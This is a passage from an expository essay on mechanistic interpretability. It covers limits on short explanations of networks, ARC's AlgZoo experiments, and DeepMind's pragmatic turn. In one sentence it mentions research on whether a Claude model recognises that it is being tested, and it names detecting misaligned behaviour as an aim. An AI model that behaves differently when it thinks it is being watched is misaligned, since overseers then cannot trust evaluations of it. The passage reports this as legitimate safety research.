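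If we study mechanisms only to predict outputs, then another source of guarantees about outputs would make studying them unnecessary. But even a perfect guarantee applies only to the network as it is now, so someone who retrains the network or edits its activations needs a new one. It also can't show whether the network reached a familiar output in an unfamiliar way. The use Jenner had in mind, mechanistic anomaly detection, checks whether a network handles a new input by the same mechanism as earlier ones, and a program could do this without anyone understanding the mechanism.

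### Whether a short description must exist

A mechanism may be worth describing even if no description of it is short enough for people to follow. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the guiding idea of research on mechanisms is that such descriptions exist, and researchers don't yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this belief the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They present it as a conjecture, but think the research can't succeed unless it is true. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) discusses a weak version, in which people can understand most of the important behaviour of a suitable system rather than all of it. The paper's formal results don't depend on the principle, which is only a hope that guides the choice of descriptions.

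Seiller gives a reason for pessimism by arguing that the proportion of programs with a succinct algorithm approaches zero as programs get larger. He defines an algorithm as a finite diagram whose arrows stand for operations on data, and calls it succinct if its size grows more slowly than the size of the programs that carry it out.

Seiller concludes from a counting argument that we shouldn't expect a network with generic parameters to have a succinct algorithm. There are 2¹⁰⁰ 100-bit programs, but fewer than 2⁵¹ descriptions of at most 50 bits. If each description yields only one program, at most about one program in 560 trillion can have a description that short.

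The conclusion is limited because the count requires a fixed procedure that rebuilds the exact program from the algorithm. Without this requirement, any program would have a one-step algorithm, "do what this program does". But most useful descriptions of networks leave out details on purpose, so nobody could rebuild the weights from them. The gap-and-sum algorithm, for example, fits many networks.

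Training also doesn't pick parameters at random, so even if most possible networks have no succinct algorithm, a trained one may have one. Seiller leaves open whether trained networks do, and suggests that any such structure should also be recoverable from the training data.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a result about systems that perform well. They show that four conditions can't all hold together: the environment is complex, the system performs well, people can understand the explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful. Since an explanation must be short for people to understand it, they work with its length. Leaving out some small terms, their inequality is:

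average log perplexity + length of the explanation ≥ average complexity of the right output

Perplexity measures how low a probability the system assigns to the right outputs, so a good system has low perplexity. The complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the input.

A completely faithful explanation of a system lets you calculate the probabilities the system assigns to outputs. As in data compression, you can use those probabilities to encode the correct output, and the code is short if the system performs well. The explanation and the code are enough to produce the correct output, so together they can't be much shorter than the shortest program that produces it.

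A "completely faithful" explanation here has to give the probability of every output to any desired precision, but it doesn't have to describe any internal steps. The limit therefore also applies to explanations that describe only the input–output function. For a system that writes long and complicated texts, even a purely functional description may have to be long.

The limit is much weaker for small tasks. If the right output is a name or a two-digit sum, a program can simply store it, so its complexity is low and the inequality allows a short explanation. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for an application, and designing AI governance on the assumption that explanations will remain incomplete.

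### Trying to explain very small networks completely

None of these arguments settles how hard it is to explain a particular trained network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that looks for mechanistic explanations of neural networks, created *AlgZoo* (2026) to study this question. It is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

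Unusually, ARC defines an explanation as an estimate of how well the network performs, deduced from its weights instead of measured on sample inputs. ARC judges such estimates in two ways. The first compares their accuracy with that of sampling, given the same amount of computation. The second, called surprise accounting, adds the surprise in the explanation itself to any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy. A yes-or-no check adds one bit to the total, and finding that two numbers match to within one part in 2¹¹ adds 11. ARC considers the network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it.

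The smallest network that ARC describes in detail takes lists of two numbers. Its output depends on a weighted difference between them, with different weights in each of six regions of possible inputs. The explanation contains these checks:

- the signs of all ten parameters, and whether each of four of them is larger or smaller than 1 in size (14 bits)
- which of the two weights is larger in each of four regions (4 bits)
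- that the two weights are nearly equal in each of the other two regions (22 bits)

From these 40 bits, ARC deduced that the network makes about one mistake in 13,000 lists, which is very close to the measured rate. Getting a similar estimate by sampling would have required tens of thousands of lists. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation, so it counts this network as fully understood.

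| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Network's accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | 100% | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | Partial |

Checking regions one at a time doesn't work for long lists, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the network with 432 parameters, ARC instead looked for neurons with recognisable roles. One neuron approximately tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Others help to compute the largest number when one position is left out, which gives the second-largest number if that position holds the largest.

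Using this idea, ARC built a network by hand that does better than the trained one. But it needs 22 hidden neurons instead of 16, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its own design. ARC analysed five of the 16 trained neurons in this way, but most of the other 11 are more densely connected, and the approximation errors grow as the neurons become more complex. ARC therefore has a good algorithm for the task but can't show that the trained network uses it throughout.

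In his August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described such models as remarkably hard to interpret fully. He proposed matching the accuracy of sampling as a practical intermediate target. This wouldn't amount to full understanding, but ARC would consider it a major breakthrough even for the 432-parameter network.

These results are discouraging for anyone hoping to explain a whole language model, but they depend on a demanding standard. An explanation that correctly identifies the roles of five neurons can still be used to answer questions about those neurons, even if it doesn't yield a good estimate of the network's accuracy.

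### How much detail is worth seeking

Researchers disagree about whether to keep pursuing complete explanations. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's statement of its new approach, recommends choosing a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for a real safety goal, and trying the simplest methods on it first. These include prompting the model, reading its written reasoning, and steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to its activations. The statement recommends complicated methods only when simple ones fail. It describes exploring out of curiosity as still useful, but recommends setting a time limit and ending with a test on a proxy task.

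Neel Nanda, a member of the team, defended the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). He pointed to Anthropic's research on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises that someone is testing it, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, Nanda thought the most ambitious vision of the field "is probably dead" because he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

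One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that almost nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will become useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans that would produce useful results within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* calls it "quietly broken" to keep interpretability tools but judge them by a chosen practical measure.

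Historical examples show that basic research can prove useful unexpectedly, but not how often it does, so they are weak evidence about any particular programme. If a proxy task tests only outputs on familiar inputs, the lookup table and the adder get the same score, and a wrong account of the mechanism can look as useful as the right one. The team can avoid this by choosing tasks that involve unfamiliar inputs or changes to the network's internals. *Evaluating Explanations* counts practical usefulness as one kind of "fruitfulness", which is an explanation's success on data that was not available when it was devised. It treats fruitfulness as one virtue among several, along with simplicity and consistency.

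ARC criticises the ambitious side for a different reason. It thinks researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding very complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. Language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so ARC regards explaining AlgZoo's small networks as practically a prerequisite for explaining large ones. It wants an automatic method that could eventually work at any scale, even if people can't read the resulting explanations. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's returning executive director describes this programme as an ambitious bet and plans to use the explanations to detect and correct misaligned behaviour.

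Part of the disagreement is about purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Dmitry Vaintrob's saying that people can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision, and they add that one must also choose how to measure precision. Someone who wants to steer a model may need only a rough account, whereas a guarantee for a safety-critical system may require a very precise one.

Researchers can also establish a narrow claim about a mechanism without explaining the rest of the network. A method by He and colleagues keeps making interventions until the evidence for a claim is strong enough, with a fixed limit on the risk of error. One such claim is that some set of at most two attention heads carries the answer in a given task. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, they established 220 of 223 such claims, and in 89% of cases the number of interventions fell within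 the range they had predicted. Testing a claim directly took at most about a tenth as many interventions as estimating the whole mechanism.
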